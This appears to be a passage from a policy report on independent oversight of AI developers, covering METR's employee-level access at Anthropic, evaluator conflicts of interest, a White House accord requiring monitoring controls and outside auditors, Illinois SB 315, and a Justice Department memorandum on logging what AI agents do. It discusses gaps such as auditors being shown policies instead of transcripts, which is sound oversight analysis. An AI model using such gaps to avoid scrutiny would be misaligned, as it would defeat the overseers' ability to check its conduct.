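Anthropic has so far given the broadest access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that staff from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, the six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to speak freely to them.

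METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can ask it to remove only certain kinds of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can tell the public what kind of material it removed and whether it thought the removal was justified. Two lower tiers of evaluators get less information, and evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety organisation SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish.

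Six people can't read much of what a company like Anthropic produces. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs makes this objection in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, and calls such audits "sampling error dressed up as assurance". If one of the longer transcripts takes 150 hours to read, six people each working 2,000 hours a year could read about 80 of them a year, far fewer than the Hugging Face investigation involved. METR's staff will therefore have to rely on machine readers. If they use Claude, their reader will come from the company they are evaluating.

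Krell is too harsh on sampling as a way to estimate how common a problem is, but his criticism is right for rare events. METR's access helps more with those, because its researchers can ask employees what worried them and then search for the relevant records.

Anthropic's arrangement with the consultancy Accenture is less independent. Anthropic writes that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and not depend on it financially or operationally. But *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the evaluation and that the two have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. American rules already bar an accounting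 firm from auditing a listed company with which it has a direct business relationship, other than as an ordinary customer.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the terms fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord, which asks for less than Altman had promised.

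All these rights to read come from agreements with the companies. A developer that dislikes a report could decline to renew its agreement, and an evaluator that wants to keep its access knows this. METR's freedom to publish reduces the danger, because the public would probably learn that a developer had refused to renew.

### The White House accord and Illinois SB 315

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is one page long and voluntary, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

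The companies promised four layers of checks:

- controls that monitor models during training and use
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
- a committee of independent directors that receives the reports.

The accord's text, reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, says the outside auditor is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". That clause doesn't mention logs or transcripts, so a company could offer its auditor a set of policies and a demonstration instead. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the signatories did not accept a government-appointed auditor or a common method of testing.

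Power's argument applies closely to this design, because only the first layer deals with what the models do, and the other three check the controls or receive reports about them. An auditor could avoid the problem by taking a random sample of transcripts that the company's monitors had passed and having people read them blind, but the clause doesn't require this.

Officials and the companies met on 3 December 2026 to set dates. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. The companies also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have their board committees meet by then. These dates make it easier to check whether a company has hired an auditor, but not whether the auditor can read anything useful.

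In Illinois, SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. A legal duty has an advantage over the accord because a company can't drop it when its priorities change. But requiring an audit doesn't necessarily give the auditor the right to choose which records to read. If the developer picks the transcripts, the auditor will be in the same position as the Hugging Face investigators when they had only OpenAI's first selection.

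The accord's signatories acknowledged that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If legislators do, the Gujarat experiment suggests a better model than letting each developer hire its own auditor. Developers could pay into a common fund, an independent body could assign the auditors, and a second team could reread some of the same records.

### The Justice Department memorandum

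A right to read records is useless if nobody kept them. On the day of the accord meeting, Attorney General Todd Blanche sent federal prosecutors a nine-page memorandum on how to judge the compliance programmes of companies that develop or use AI. The Department of Justice (2026) published it in coordination with its Super Intelligence Task Force, whose original duties included writing such guidance (*The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*, The National Law Review). Trump had ordered federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but the memorandum's definition covers many ordinary business tools as well as the most advanced models.

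Blanche told prosecutors to consider whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what people instructed, decided and did, what warnings they received, and what the AI system did. Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*, writes that prosecutors may ask, for example, whether independent staff can retrace an agent's actions across several systems and outside companies, and whether the company can preserve the evidence once an investigation begins.

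Robinson imagines an agent that changes the price in a supplier's contract, emails the supplier and places the order overnight. To account for what the agent did, the company would need the instructions and permissions it gave the agent, a log of the agent's tool calls, and the email and order. An investigator could then compare the company's copy of the email with the supplier's.

Some of this evidence disappears under zero data retention, an arrangement in which the model's provider doesn't store prompts or answers. Blanche singled it out as a choice that prosecutors should examine to see whether it was reasonable. A company that uses it could still satisfy them by keeping its own log, but without any records it would struggle to show what its agent had done.

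The memorandum "creates no new legal obligations" (quoted in Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*) and prescribes no method of keeping records. It matters because a compliance programme can influence a decision to bring charges. Unexpected behaviour by an AI system is not a crime by itself, and poor controls do not usually prove criminal intent. But companies and their staff cannot escape liability by handing a task to an AI system. Prosecutors may give a company credit for a sound programme that failed to prevent misconduct, especially if the company detected the problem in time to correct and report it.

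Companies therefore have reasons both to keep logs and to delete them. A full record can earn credit for a company or clear an employee, but it can also provide evidence for a prosecution or a lawsuit. The memorandum gives companies more reason to keep records, but only if they think an investigation is likely. It gives evaluators and the public no new right to read them, and prosecutors could already obtain existing records with a subpoena or a warrant.

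Blanche also wrote that telling a system to "follow the law" does not by itself show that a compliance programme works. Prosecutors are supposed to ask whether the programme works in practice, a question Power thought auditors tended to avoid. But prosecutors will usually ask it only after something has gone wrong, and only about the few companies they investigate.

Keeping more logs also puts more private information at risk. Robinson lists the treatment of companies that delete data to comply with privacy law as an issue to watch. A company could reduce the conflict between keeping records and protecting privacy by keeping detailed logs of agents that can spend money, sign contracts or change other systems, and deleting ordinary conversations sooner. But it would have to choose before knowing which records an investigator would need.
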